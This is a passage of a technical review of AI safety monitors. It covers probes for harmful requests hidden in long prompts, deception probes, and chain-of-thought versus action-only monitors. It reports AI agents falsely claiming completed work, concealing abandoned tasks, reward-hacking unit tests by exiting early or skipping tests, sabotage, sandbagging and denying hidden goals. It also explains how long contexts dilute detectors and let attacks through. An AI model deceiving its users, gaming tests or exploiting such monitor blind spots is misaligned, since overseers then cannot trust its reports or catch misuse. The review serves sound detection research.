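| Embedded requests | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
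| Harmless prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The probes also flagged at least 96% of plain harmful requests from two other collections, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain why they missed embedded requests. A lower threshold would catch more embedded requests, but it would also flag more harmless prompts, and the probes already flagged 23 to 36% of those.

SafeSwitch's second network can't correct these misses. Since $p_{\text{comply}}$ is at most 1, the product of the two probabilities can't exceed $p_{\text{harmful}}$. If the first network outputs 0.17, the refusal head stays off even when the second gives a probability of 1 that the model will comply.

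Doda then ran the same probe at every token of the missed prompts. The templates sometimes alter a request, so Doda could find the original wording in only 279 of the 696 missed prompts. In all 279, the probe scored above the threshold somewhere inside the request. On Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the last token. Scores for plain harmful requests usually stayed high to the end. Doda concludes that the probe can often detect evidence of harm earlier in the prompt but no longer can at the last token.

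This evidence is weaker than it looks because harmless prompts also produce a high score followed by a low one. On Llama, the highest score in XSTest's harmless prompts averaged 0.998 too, and the last token averaged 0.229. Flagging every prompt with any token above the threshold would catch every embedded request, but also every harmless prompt in XSTest. The probe was trained only on last tokens, so its scores on other tokens may not mean much.

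Enlarging the probe did not reliably improve recall on embedded requests. The probe compresses each activation to 64 units, and Doda tried up to 1,024. Recall rose from 72% to 78% for Llama, barely changed for Mistral (87% to 88%), and fell from 64% to 56% for OLMo3. The directions that the probe reads may explain why. Doda took the average difference between the missed prompts and harmless ones, and found that only 2.4 to 3.5% of its squared length lay in those directions. For Llama and Mistral, whose activations have 4,096 entries, a random direction would have about 1.6% (64 divided by 4,096). The probe had learned to separate plain harmful prompts from harmless ones, and nothing in its training data would have trained it to use other directions.

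### Following the activations through the prompt

Doda got much better results from the same training prompts by modelling the whole path of the activations. The method first compresses each activation to 64 numbers. It then fits one *hidden Markov model* to the paths of harmful prompts and another to those of harmless prompts. Such a model assumes that a sequence moves between a few hidden states, two in this case, each of which tends to produce certain values. For a new path $z$ of $n$ tokens, the score is

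$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\log p_{\text{harmful}}(z) - \log p_{\text{harmless}}(z)\right]$$

and a high score means that the path looks more like those of harmful prompts. This recovered 236 of the 250 misses on Llama, 106 of 118 on Mistral and 310 of 328 on OLMo3, or 90 to 95%. It flagged between 6% and 15% of the harmless prompts, fewer than the last-token probe did.

The result shows that plain training prompts contain enough information to do better on this test, but not that the method recognises harmful requests inside other text. All the embedded prompts were harmful, and none of the harmless prompts used the same templates, so a detector that reacted to the templates themselves would have done just as well. Putting harmless requests into the same templates would be an easy way to test for this. Doda checked whether the score simply tracks length and found weak to moderate correlations within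 each set of prompts, from −0.03 to 0.48. Doda presents the method as a diagnosis, not as a detector ready for use.

### How a long text dilutes an average

A mean probe uses every token, so it doesn't depend on what is left at the end. Its weakness is length. Suppose a harmful request consists of ten adjacent tokens that each score 5, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. In a prompt of $n$ tokens, the mean is

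$$\frac{10 \times 5 - (n-10)}{n} = -1 + \frac{60}{n}$$

In a 20-token prompt, the mean score is 2, and the probe flags it. In a 1,000-token prompt, the mean is −0.94 and the probe misses it, although the request and its scores are the same. The mean drops below zero once the prompt exceeds 60 tokens. Lowering the threshold to −0.95 would catch the 1,000-token prompt but also flag any harmless prompt whose tokens averaged −0.9.

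Attention weighting delays the problem. For example, the probe might learn to give each token of the request $e^5$ (about 148) times as much weight as any other token.

| Rule | 20 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | −0.94 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 4.96 | 2.60 | −0.99 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Maximum of ten-token means | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In a 1,000-token prompt, the request gets 60% of the total weight, but in a 900,000-token prompt it gets less than 0.2% because the small weights of all the other tokens add up. In this example the attention score falls below zero at about 7,400 tokens, so a developer who tested the probe only on prompts of a few hundred words would not notice the problem.

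### Attack requests among code repositories

Gemini, Google's family of models, can read about a million tokens at once. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read one layer in the middle of the model. The team trained them on 3,175 prompts: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

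The researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on a validation set. They used the same set to choose the threshold, and counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack. None of the validation prompts in this step were long.

The researchers deliberately used test prompts that differed from the training prompts. Security experts had collected and labelled the short attacks, all under 10,000 tokens. To make long attacks, the researchers put harmful requests before, after or between whole code repositories. They made long harmless prompts in a similar way from ordinary coding questions, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Because the researchers knew how each long prompt was made, they could label it without reading all the code.

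The design the researchers selected for further experiments combines attention with rolling means. It takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. Tokens outside a window can't dilute that window's average. The design uses ten *heads*, separate sets of learned weights that each respond to something different.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
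|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention within rolling windows (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Moving average of linear scores | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Maximum | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum, using a trained attention probe | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

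The mean probe missed nearly every long attack, as the dilution example suggests, and the attention probe did only a little better. The paper says at one point that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long prompts, but in these results the attention probe raised none, and all its errors were missed attacks.

These two probes also have the lowest false positive rates on long prompts, but they would miss almost every harmful long prompt. A developer who watched only the alarms in daily use would probably still be pleased with them, because they would almost never flag an innocent user who had pasted in a large codebase.

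Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already warned in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that mean probes do worse on long inputs because dangerous content may be a tiny part of the text. In their tests of requests about biological weapons, the mean probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tried. To fix this, they used the moving average in the table, which weights the newest token and the average so far equally, then keeps the highest value.

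### The false alarms of a maximum

A maximum can't be diluted, but a longer text gives it more chances to go wrong. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. A harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens then sets off a false alarm 0.1% of the time. For a prompt of 900,000 tokens the probability is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{900{,}000} \approx 59\%$$

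Scores of neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the real numbers will differ, but the 20-head maximum shows the same pattern, flagging 1.1% of ordinary short prompts and 82% of long harmless ones. A probe like this catches every long attack mainly because it flags most long prompts, whether or not they are harmful.

Averaging over a short window removes most stray scores. If a single token scores 8 and its neighbours score −1, the maximum is 8, but the mean of any ten-token window containing that token is −0.1. The moving average is less protective because the newest token counts for half, so here it reaches 3.5. That may be why it flagged 13.6% of the long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about computer security. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic average over a sliding window when they train their probes, because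 one token with a misleadingly high activation could otherwise cause a whole text to be flagged.

Choosing a window length means guessing how long the harmful part will be. With the 40-token window that McKenzie and colleagues used, the ten-token request from the earlier example would average only 0.5, and a five-token request would average −0.25 and be missed. Shorter windows catch shorter requests but do less to average out stray scores.

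### Training on long prompts

The attention probe can learn to handle long prompts if it trains on some. After such training, it missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, but training cost 22 times as much. The main problem is memory. In a model with activations as wide as Llama-3.3-70B's, one layer's activations for a 900,000-token prompt would take about 15 GB at two bytes per number. Kramár and colleagues could not fit their long training data in their chips' memory, so they built a system that kept moving it in and out.

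The rolling design did almost as well as the attention probe trained on long prompts, without using any long prompts in its own training. Its error was 2.64% on the paper's overall measure, which weights false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, compared with 2.38% for the attention probe. Google's automated search system AlphaEvolve, which generated and tested about 2,500 designs, also ended up with probes that use maxima. The best one had an overall error of 2.53% and missed 4.8% of long attacks, although the search had used some long prompts to judge candidates.

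A better combining rule can replace most of the compute-heavy training, but the probe still has to be tested on long prompts. The mean probe and the rolling probe were only five percentage points apart on short attacks, and it showed up only in tests on long prompts that one of them was nearly useless there. Testing also takes much less compute than training, since each prompt goes through the model and the probe only once.

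### What short, plain test sets leave out

A developer who chose a probe from tests on short inputs could easily pick the wrong one. Kramár and colleagues compared their designs on public datasets, using a different model and training and test examples of the same kind. The attention design, which had missed 88% of long attacks on Gemini, came top with a median AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.979 for the rolling design.

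McKenzie and colleagues' results would have supported the same conclusion. They trained probes to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, using texts of about 20 to 200 words, and tested them on six other datasets with inputs of up to 4,000 tokens. During development, attention probes did best overall, mean probes were close behind, and last-token probes were consistently poor. The best probes had average AUROCs above 0.91. These are good results for texts of that length, and the researchers had no reason to expect the mean to fail on them. But some handwritten examples hinted at a problem with embedded requests. The attention probe's score could drop when a harmful request followed an innocent one about planning a holiday.

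In Doda's table, recall on plain requests doesn't help to rank models by how well their probes detect embedded ones. Plain recall differed by at most half a percentage point across the three models, while embedded recall ranged from 64% to 87% and was highest for the model with the lowest plain recall.

Probes that handle long prompts well can still miss other kinds of attack. The selected Gemini probe missed 26% of attacks in which the user starts with innocent questions and becomes explicit over several turns, and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. The attention probe trained on long prompts missed 29% and 36%, respectively. Some of these misses come from the choice of threshold. In an earlier version of the analysis, which gave missed attacks a fifth as much weight, the same rolling design missed 70% of the rewritten attacks and 10% of the long ones.

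Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to read and judge the whole text, takes more compute than a probe but also missed attacks. It missed 21% of the rewritten attacks and 14% of those spread over several turns, fewer than the selected probe in both cases. It missed 6.1% of long attacks, twice as many as the probe, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13.4%, so either model's outputs would be a flawed reference for long prompts. Google now uses probes of this kind in Gemini, and the paper also tests combining them with a language model that handles uncertain cases.

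A more informative test would place the same harmful request at the beginning, middle and end of texts of several lengths. It would use one threshold throughout, because a developer has to choose one before seeing the prompts. It would also include harmless requests in the same surroundings, as Google's long prompts did and Doda's test did not. Without harmless requests, the maximum that uses a trained attention probe would look like the best design in the table, although it flagged 44% of long harmless prompts.

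Developers have to repeat the test when the model changes, because a probe's weights only fit the activations they were trained on. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) offers a partial workaround. It describes each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of example texts, which makes different models comparable, and then reuses a probe from one model on another. On one safety dataset, the average AUROC was 0.949 when the probe stayed on its own model and 0.864 when it moved to a new one, even with the most transferable probe. A developer who relied on the first figure after switching models would overestimate the probe's performance and could not detect the error from its scores.

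## Deception probes: high test scores and missed lies

Developers can label training data for a harmful-request probe by reading the prompts, since it is usually clear whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. Lies are harder to label because a false answer may be an honest mistake, and the same words, such as "I don't know", can be true from one model and a lie from another. Researchers still train probes to detect lies because a probe might detect one that can't be identified from the text alone.

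### Training on honest and dishonest instructions

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard recipe for training deception probes, which comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). The researcher writes two system prompts, which are instructions that a model receives before the conversation. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other a deceptive person. The researcher then supplies the same reply, such as a fact about blue whales, under both prompts and saves the model's activations. The probe learns to tell from these activations which prompt the model received. The recipe leaves out the last five tokens, so the probe can't simply learn whether the statement is true.

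Each example's label comes from the instruction the model was given, and the model never has to choose to lie. The method assumes that a model told to deceive has similar activations to one that deceives for its own reasons.

Early results showed AUROCs of at least 0.96 and recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work and found an apparent error in the threshold. The detector averages its token scores over a response, but the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens. After they corrected this, recall fell to 73.2%. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it could not have revealed the error.

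### What counts as a lie

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To apply that label, a researcher has to know what the model believed and what it was trying to do.

A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably learned a reflex, and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Role-play is also ambiguous. In one test, the model plays a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach in the form of a scene from a novel, with descriptions of the agent's posture and gaze. The test would count this as dishonest, although writing a character who lies isn't lying. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini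 that it was Qwen, a different AI model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim.

Many researchers label lies instead, which are statements that the model believes to be false. This avoids having to establish intent, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that others had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. One had been trained to secretly believe that its user was female, but it assumed a male user 23% of the time. If a model has no such belief, a probe that detects no lie may be right, but the test will count the result as a miss.

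Smith and colleagues also pointed out a circularity. To include a lie in a test, someone must show that the model believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. A test can therefore include only lies that someone already knows how to detect in some setting, and the lies that matter most may be harder to detect.

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs appear in their chains of thought. For example, one reasons that the user is female and uses feminine forms when it translates into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of recall and the share of honest answers that the detector does not flag. The standard probe scored 0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for and 0.52 on the trained models, where guessing would score 0.5. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so a badly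 placed threshold explains part of the failure. An AI judge that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected for beliefs visible there.

### Why AgentDecept's probe missed so many runs

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang and colleagues compared each agent's report with a record of what the agent had seen and done, to avoid questions of intent. *Falsification* is an explicit claim that the record contradicts. *Concealment* is leaving out an important fact the agent already knew, and *equivocation* is evasive wording about a problem it had seen. In one case of falsification, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota during a Gmail clean-up, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

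The falsification probe's AUROC of 0.979 is consistent with its recall of 56.8% at a 2% false positive rate and 18.9% at 1%, because most of the deceptive runs scored just below the strict thresholds. Of the 37 runs, 7 scored above the 1% threshold, another 14 fell between the 1% and 2% thresholds, and the other 16 fell between 2% and 5%. If each run sat in the middle of its band, the average share of harmless turns that a deceptive run outscored would be

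$$1 - \frac{7 \times 0.005 + 14 \times 0.015 + 16 \times 0.035}{37} \approx 0.978$$

This is close to the reported AUROC, but the comparison is rough because the AUROC is calculated over whole runs and the false positive rates over individual turns.

The test provides little evidence about concealment. Real examples were scarce, so Zhang and colleagues trained their concealment and equivocation probes partly on invented dialogues. When they let any of the three probes flag a run, the test gained only two deceptive runs, and recall at a 2% false positive rate fell to 35.9%. But concealment made up 14 of the 58 deceptive runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the judge could classify. In one, a user asked Sonnet to add and remove items in Spotify. Sonnet made the additions, abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility, and reported only the additions. A probe for false claims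 may miss that kind of omission.

### What the probes were reading

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the prompts, facts, layers and choice of tokens. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC on Gemma 2 9B and 71.0% on Llama 3.3 70B. On Gemma, the layer explained 2.7% and the facts 2.5%. The researchers conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive. They may, but the prompt is the only difference between the two halves of the training data, so a probe could be detecting anything that the prompts change.

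In one of their examples, a model played a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company's reputation. The standard probe flagged the model's truthful answer about software problems in the 737 MAX. That answer went against the model's role, so the probe may have been detecting disobedience instead.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this idea on eight earlier probes. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, which answered factual questions both as ordinary assistants and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model said as an ordinary assistant. This counts role-play as lying, which Smith and colleagues might dispute, but the researchers argue that a user receives the same misinformation either way.

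Most of the probes did fairly well at first. But every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the ordinary prompt, so a probe could score perfectly by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore placed true and false answers after the same character prompt. In a separate compliance test, they asked questions such as "What is 7+6?" and told the model to answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it.

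The table shows AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the earlier probes and a new one that the researchers trained.

| What the probe was trained on | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
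| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, including demands for wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

An AUROC far below 0.5 means the probe usually ranks the true answer as more deceptive than the lie. Every earlier probe except one scored below 0.4 on the compliance test, and the exception ranked answers backwards on some other tests. The probes had apparently learned to treat obedient answers as honest.

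The new probe is linear, and its training data included questions where the system prompt demanded the wrong answer, so obeying the prompt no longer always meant telling the truth. Von Klinski and colleagues designed that data to remove the compliance cue, so the perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, and the result with the same character prompt is better evidence. There are probably other misleading cues. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the compliance test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

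Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows with a simple game how a probe can confuse the truth with the expected answer. The model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival. Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. The true bit and the expected answer are always the same there, so the training data can't determine which one the probe learns. With a rival they are always opposites, so

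$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{expected answer}} = 1$$

In a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned through rewards to deceive rivals, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The truth could therefore still be decoded from them, although someone who saw only the first result might conclude that the model had stopped representing it. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples. The prompt also stated the secret bit, so the probe may only have detected a copy of it.

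Another of Jayabahu's results is more worrying for developers. Two probes for Llama 3.1 8B both classified new conversations with allies perfectly, but their AUROCs with rivals were 0.080 and 0.986, a difference developers could not have predicted from the probes' accuracy with allies.

### Lies with different subjects and motives

Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on many kinds of lie. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models, in seven datasets that vary what the lie is about and why the model tells it. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on 1,000 examples from a separate collection of truthful and dishonest replies, then tested them on four of the datasets. These are the results for a linear probe two thirds of the way through Mistral Small 3.1, flagging any response that scored above 0.5:

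| What the lie is about | Why the model lies | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, such as whether it is human | A prompt tells it to convince the user | 0.84 | 99% |
| The user's gender | It was trained to keep this secret | 0.56 | 10% |
| The answer to a hazardous question | The context is harmful | 0.31 | 76% |
| Whether it knows a hazardous answer | The context is harmful | 0.13 | 0% |

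The third row shows why recall should be reported with a false positive rate. The probe flagged 76% of the lies, but it tended to give honest answers even higher scores. Probes that were trained on each dataset's own lies and applied to the model's answer to a follow-up question had AUROCs between 0.82 and 1.00. The activations therefore contained usable information, but the ordinary probes had learned the wrong pattern.

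To label the last two datasets, Kretschmar and colleagues first asked the models the same questions in a neutral setting. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) explains that, in the last dataset, a denial counts as a lie if the model had shown that it knew the answer, and as honest if it had not. This is reasonable evidence of what the model believes, but it doesn't settle what the model is trying to do. In an early version of the hazardous-question test, Smith and colleagues saw Gemma 3 27B choose a wrong answer and then tell the user that it was deliberately trying to disrupt their plan, which is hardly deception. Kretschmar's team has since revised the test.

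In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes on Llama 3.3 70B transfer between datasets. Probes trained on one dataset had an average AUROC of 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the others. In 6 of the 30 combinations of training and test data, they did worse than guessing.

In one of the benchmark's datasets, models falsely deny knowing a hazardous answer. A standard probe had an AUROC of 0.936 on this dataset, but it flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold. The benchmark sets this threshold so that 1% of answers to ordinary instructions exceed it. AUROC only compares the lies with honest answers from the same dataset, so it can be high even if all the lies and honest answers score below the threshold.

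Even the 0.936 is less impressive than it looks. Of the 139 lies, 125 deny knowing the answer, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers do. A rule that flags every such denial has an AUROC of

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{125}{139} + 1 - \frac{135}{2000}\right) \approx 0.916$$

without reading a single activation. When Al Zami and colleagues compared only replies with exactly the same words, the probe's AUROC was 0.779. About one in forty random directions in the activations scored 0.733 or higher on the same replies.

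The researchers also built a detector from the difference between a model's average activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. On Llama, this detector had an average AUROC of 0.899 across five datasets, compared with 0.778 for the standard probe at the same layer. On Qwen2.5-72B it scored 0.441, worse than guessing. At a 1% false positive rate within each dataset, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

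### More training data

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results with more varied data and more complex probes. They collected 163,016 transcripts in 28 categories and labelled whether the last response contradicted something the context had established, such as the result of a tool call. They could mostly judge this from the transcript, without studying a particular model's beliefs. Based on a check by Claude Fable 5, about 0.7% of the labels were wrong.

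Their most complex probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the last exchange. The researchers often add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", supply the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn, and use the difference between the probe's two scores.

| What the probe had to detect | Source of the label | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden side tasks in SHADE-Arena | An AI judge marked the steps | 0.987 |
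| Hidden side tasks in BashArena | An AI judge marked the steps | 0.980 |
| False denials of a hidden goal, eight models | An AI judge that knew the goal, plus a chain-of-thought monitor | 0.904 to 0.997 on five models; 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63 on the others |

The side-task labels mark sabotage rather than lying, and the agents had instructions to carry it out. The strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions had AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.976 on the first two tests, so the probes' lead looks small. But at a 1% false positive rate, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of Qwen3.5-397B's sabotage steps than a text monitor did. The researchers set the thresholds for that rate on the test data itself, which a developer could not do in advance.

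Seven of the eight models with hidden goals came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had done poorly on them. But Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the lies that a chain-of-thought monitor flagged and the honest denials that it didn't flag, and these clear cases may be easier than average. Simply measuring how strongly each model preferred the answer that admitted the lie gave a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the transformer probe. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the added question.

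The lowest AUROC, 0.63, was for a model trained to underperform at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has the hidden goal when asked, and the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the transcript included an example of the behaviour. They may be right, but then a low score could mean either that the labels are wrong or that the probe is, which makes it hard for any test to show that the probe has failed.

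Another model steered enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company and denied doing so. The probe caught 94% of its lies to those customers at a 2% false positive rate. When the same model denied having this goal to free users, with whom it behaved normally, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. An auditor who tested the model as a free user would probably have found nothing.

The larger dataset seems to have mattered more than probe complexity. On SHADE-Arena, results kept improving as the training set grew to about 153,000 examples, and on most of the larger models all four probe designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other. Kimi K3 was an exception, where the linear probes scored 0.89 and the two most complex designs scored 0.98. Moustafa and colleagues had found that more complex probes helped only occasionally and that mixing types of lie never gave the best result, but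 they used only 1,000 training examples. The choice of examples matters too, since von Klinski and colleagues trained their linear probe on just three kinds of simple fact.

### Probes for one type of deception

Natarajan and colleagues wrote prompt pairs for 16 specific types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The standard probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best targeted probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results, which inflates the figure.

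In a fairer test, they chose the type of deception in advance and prompted a model to commit it. The matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 types but was among the three best probes for only 8. The labels again came from instructions to deceive, so the result may not apply to unprompted lies.

Some types of deception also remain hard to detect even with a well-chosen probe. For sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, the best targeted probe raised the AUROC from 0.518 to only 0.657.

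## Monitors that see only actions and answers

Probes need a model's activations. Most users can't see these, but they can still monitor what the model writes. An AI agent writes a *final answer* for the user, *tool calls*, and a chain of thought, which is its written reasoning. Tool calls are the commands it runs, the files it edits and the messages it sends, and the record usually shows their results too. An *action-only monitor* reads the tool calls and the final answer. A *chain-of-thought monitor* reads the reasoning, often along with the tool calls and final answer. Most monitors of both kinds are language models instructed to look for misbehaviour.

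A monitor that skips the chain of thought needs less compute because it reads less text. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, studied models whose chains of thought typically ran to more than 4,000 tokens. If the answer has 200 tokens, a monitor that reads both processes more than 20 times as much text as one that reads only the answer. Reasoning can also repeat private details from a user's files, so a company may not want to store it or let outside reviewers read it.

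Many developers have to rely on actions and answers because the company that made the model doesn't disclose its full reasoning. For example, outside developers see only a summary of the reasoning from Claude 4.5 models, according to *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*. One reason to withhold the full reasoning, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues write in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, is that a model may write out details about a dangerous chemical while deciding to refuse a request for them.

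### Two ways around the tests

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much worse a monitor performs when it can't see a model's reasoning. OpenAI was training a new reasoning model to add features to programs, and rewarded it when all of a program's unit tests (short automatic checks) passed. During training, the model found two ways to earn the reward without doing the work, which researchers call *reward hacking*. One used a bug to exit the program before all the tests had run. The other raised an error that made the testing software skip tests. Both hacks spread to nearly every training environment.

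The researchers had GPT-4o, a weaker model, check the runs as they came in. One copy was given only the tool calls and outputs, while the other was also given the chain of thought. To find the true cases, the researchers later searched the runs for the text patterns the two hacks leave.

| What the monitor read | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both hacks | Approximate precision |
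|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

For every 100 hacks, the action-only monitor missed 40 and raised about 14 false alarms. The monitor that also read the reasoning missed 5 and raised about 28 false alarms. Some of those extra alarms were probably correct. Both monitors looked for any kind of misbehaviour, but the text search detected only two kinds of hack, so a flag on any other kind counted as false.

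The code that gave these hacks away was in the agent's actions, where a simple text search could find it, but the action-only monitor, GPT-4o, still missed 60% of the early exits. The reasoning made the hacks easier to recognise because the agent often wrote in plain English that it wanted to get around the tests. A monitor that was better at reading code might therefore catch some of the hacks that GPT-4o missed, even without the reasoning, so the 60% miss rate shouldn't be taken as the best an action-only monitor can do.

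The text search is a good reference in that it covers every run, whether or not a monitor flagged it, which avoids the verification bias of checking only flagged cases. But the researchers could search only for hacks they already knew about. They noticed the early exits at the same time as the chain-of-thought monitor flagged them, and the monitor flagged the skipped tests before the researchers noticed them. A hack the monitor couldn't detect would have been less likely to get its own search, so the 95% probably overstates the monitor's performance.

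The monitor also caught rarer hacks that worked only on particular problems. In some runs the agent decompiled leftover files that contained the reference solution. In others it wrote its own version of an entire software library to replace the functions that checked its work. Nobody had a complete list of these hacks, so the monitor's recall on them is unknown. Baker and colleagues came across few hacks that their monitor missed, but they called this evidence anecdotal.

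### A score for comparing monitors

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a much broader test, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. The paper behind it is called *Monitoring Monitorability*. The evaluations are of three kinds:

1. *Intervention* evaluations change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
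2. *Process* evaluations use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a certain theorem, and check whether the monitor can tell which steps the model took.
3. *Outcome-property* evaluations use behaviour that researchers can verify from the result, such as cheating on a coding task, and check whether the monitor detects it.

The score is called *g-mean squared*. It multiplies the monitor's recall, also called the true positive rate, by the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone, the true negative rate:

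$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

A monitor that flags cases at random with probability $p$ scores $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25. Here are four invented monitors:

| Monitor | Recall | Harmless cases left alone | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Flags only obvious cases | 16% | 100% | 0.16 |
| Makes few mistakes of either kind | 90% | 90% | 0.81 |

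A monitor can't score well by flagging everything or nothing, but the score can still mislead. The third monitor scores below the coin, although all its alarms are correct and the coin's are uninformative. The fourth has an excellent score, but when bad transcripts are rare, its 10% false positive rate still produces far more false alarms than real ones. Anyone choosing a monitor for daily use needs to see the two rates separately.

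OpenAI found that monitors reading the chain of thought did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors reading only actions and answers. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* reports an overall score of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 for the suite. If the two rates were equal, a score of 0.75 would mean both were about 87%. One of the weakest results was on the Scruples task, which tests whether a monitor can detect reasoning about sycophancy, the tendency to please users by agreeing with them.

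For the model o4-mini, increasing the monitor's reasoning effort also raised scores faster when the monitor could read the chain of thought than when it could read only actions and answers. A developer who leaves out the chain of thought to save compute therefore can't count on recovering the lost accuracy by increasing the monitor's reasoning effort.

Models that thought for longer were generally easier to monitor, so shortening the chain of thought to save money can remove evidence. OpenAI suggests replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model can come close to the larger one's ability while being easier to monitor, but it takes more compute to run. OpenAI calls this kind of sacrifice a *monitorability tax*.

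A developer can also collect more reasoning afterwards by asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it used the hint. This takes extra compute only for the cases someone wants to examine. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, follow-up questions improved monitoring, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw the follow-up answer but not the reasoning behind it, so the models' reasoning contained more useful information than their answers to the user.

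### When the score measures noise

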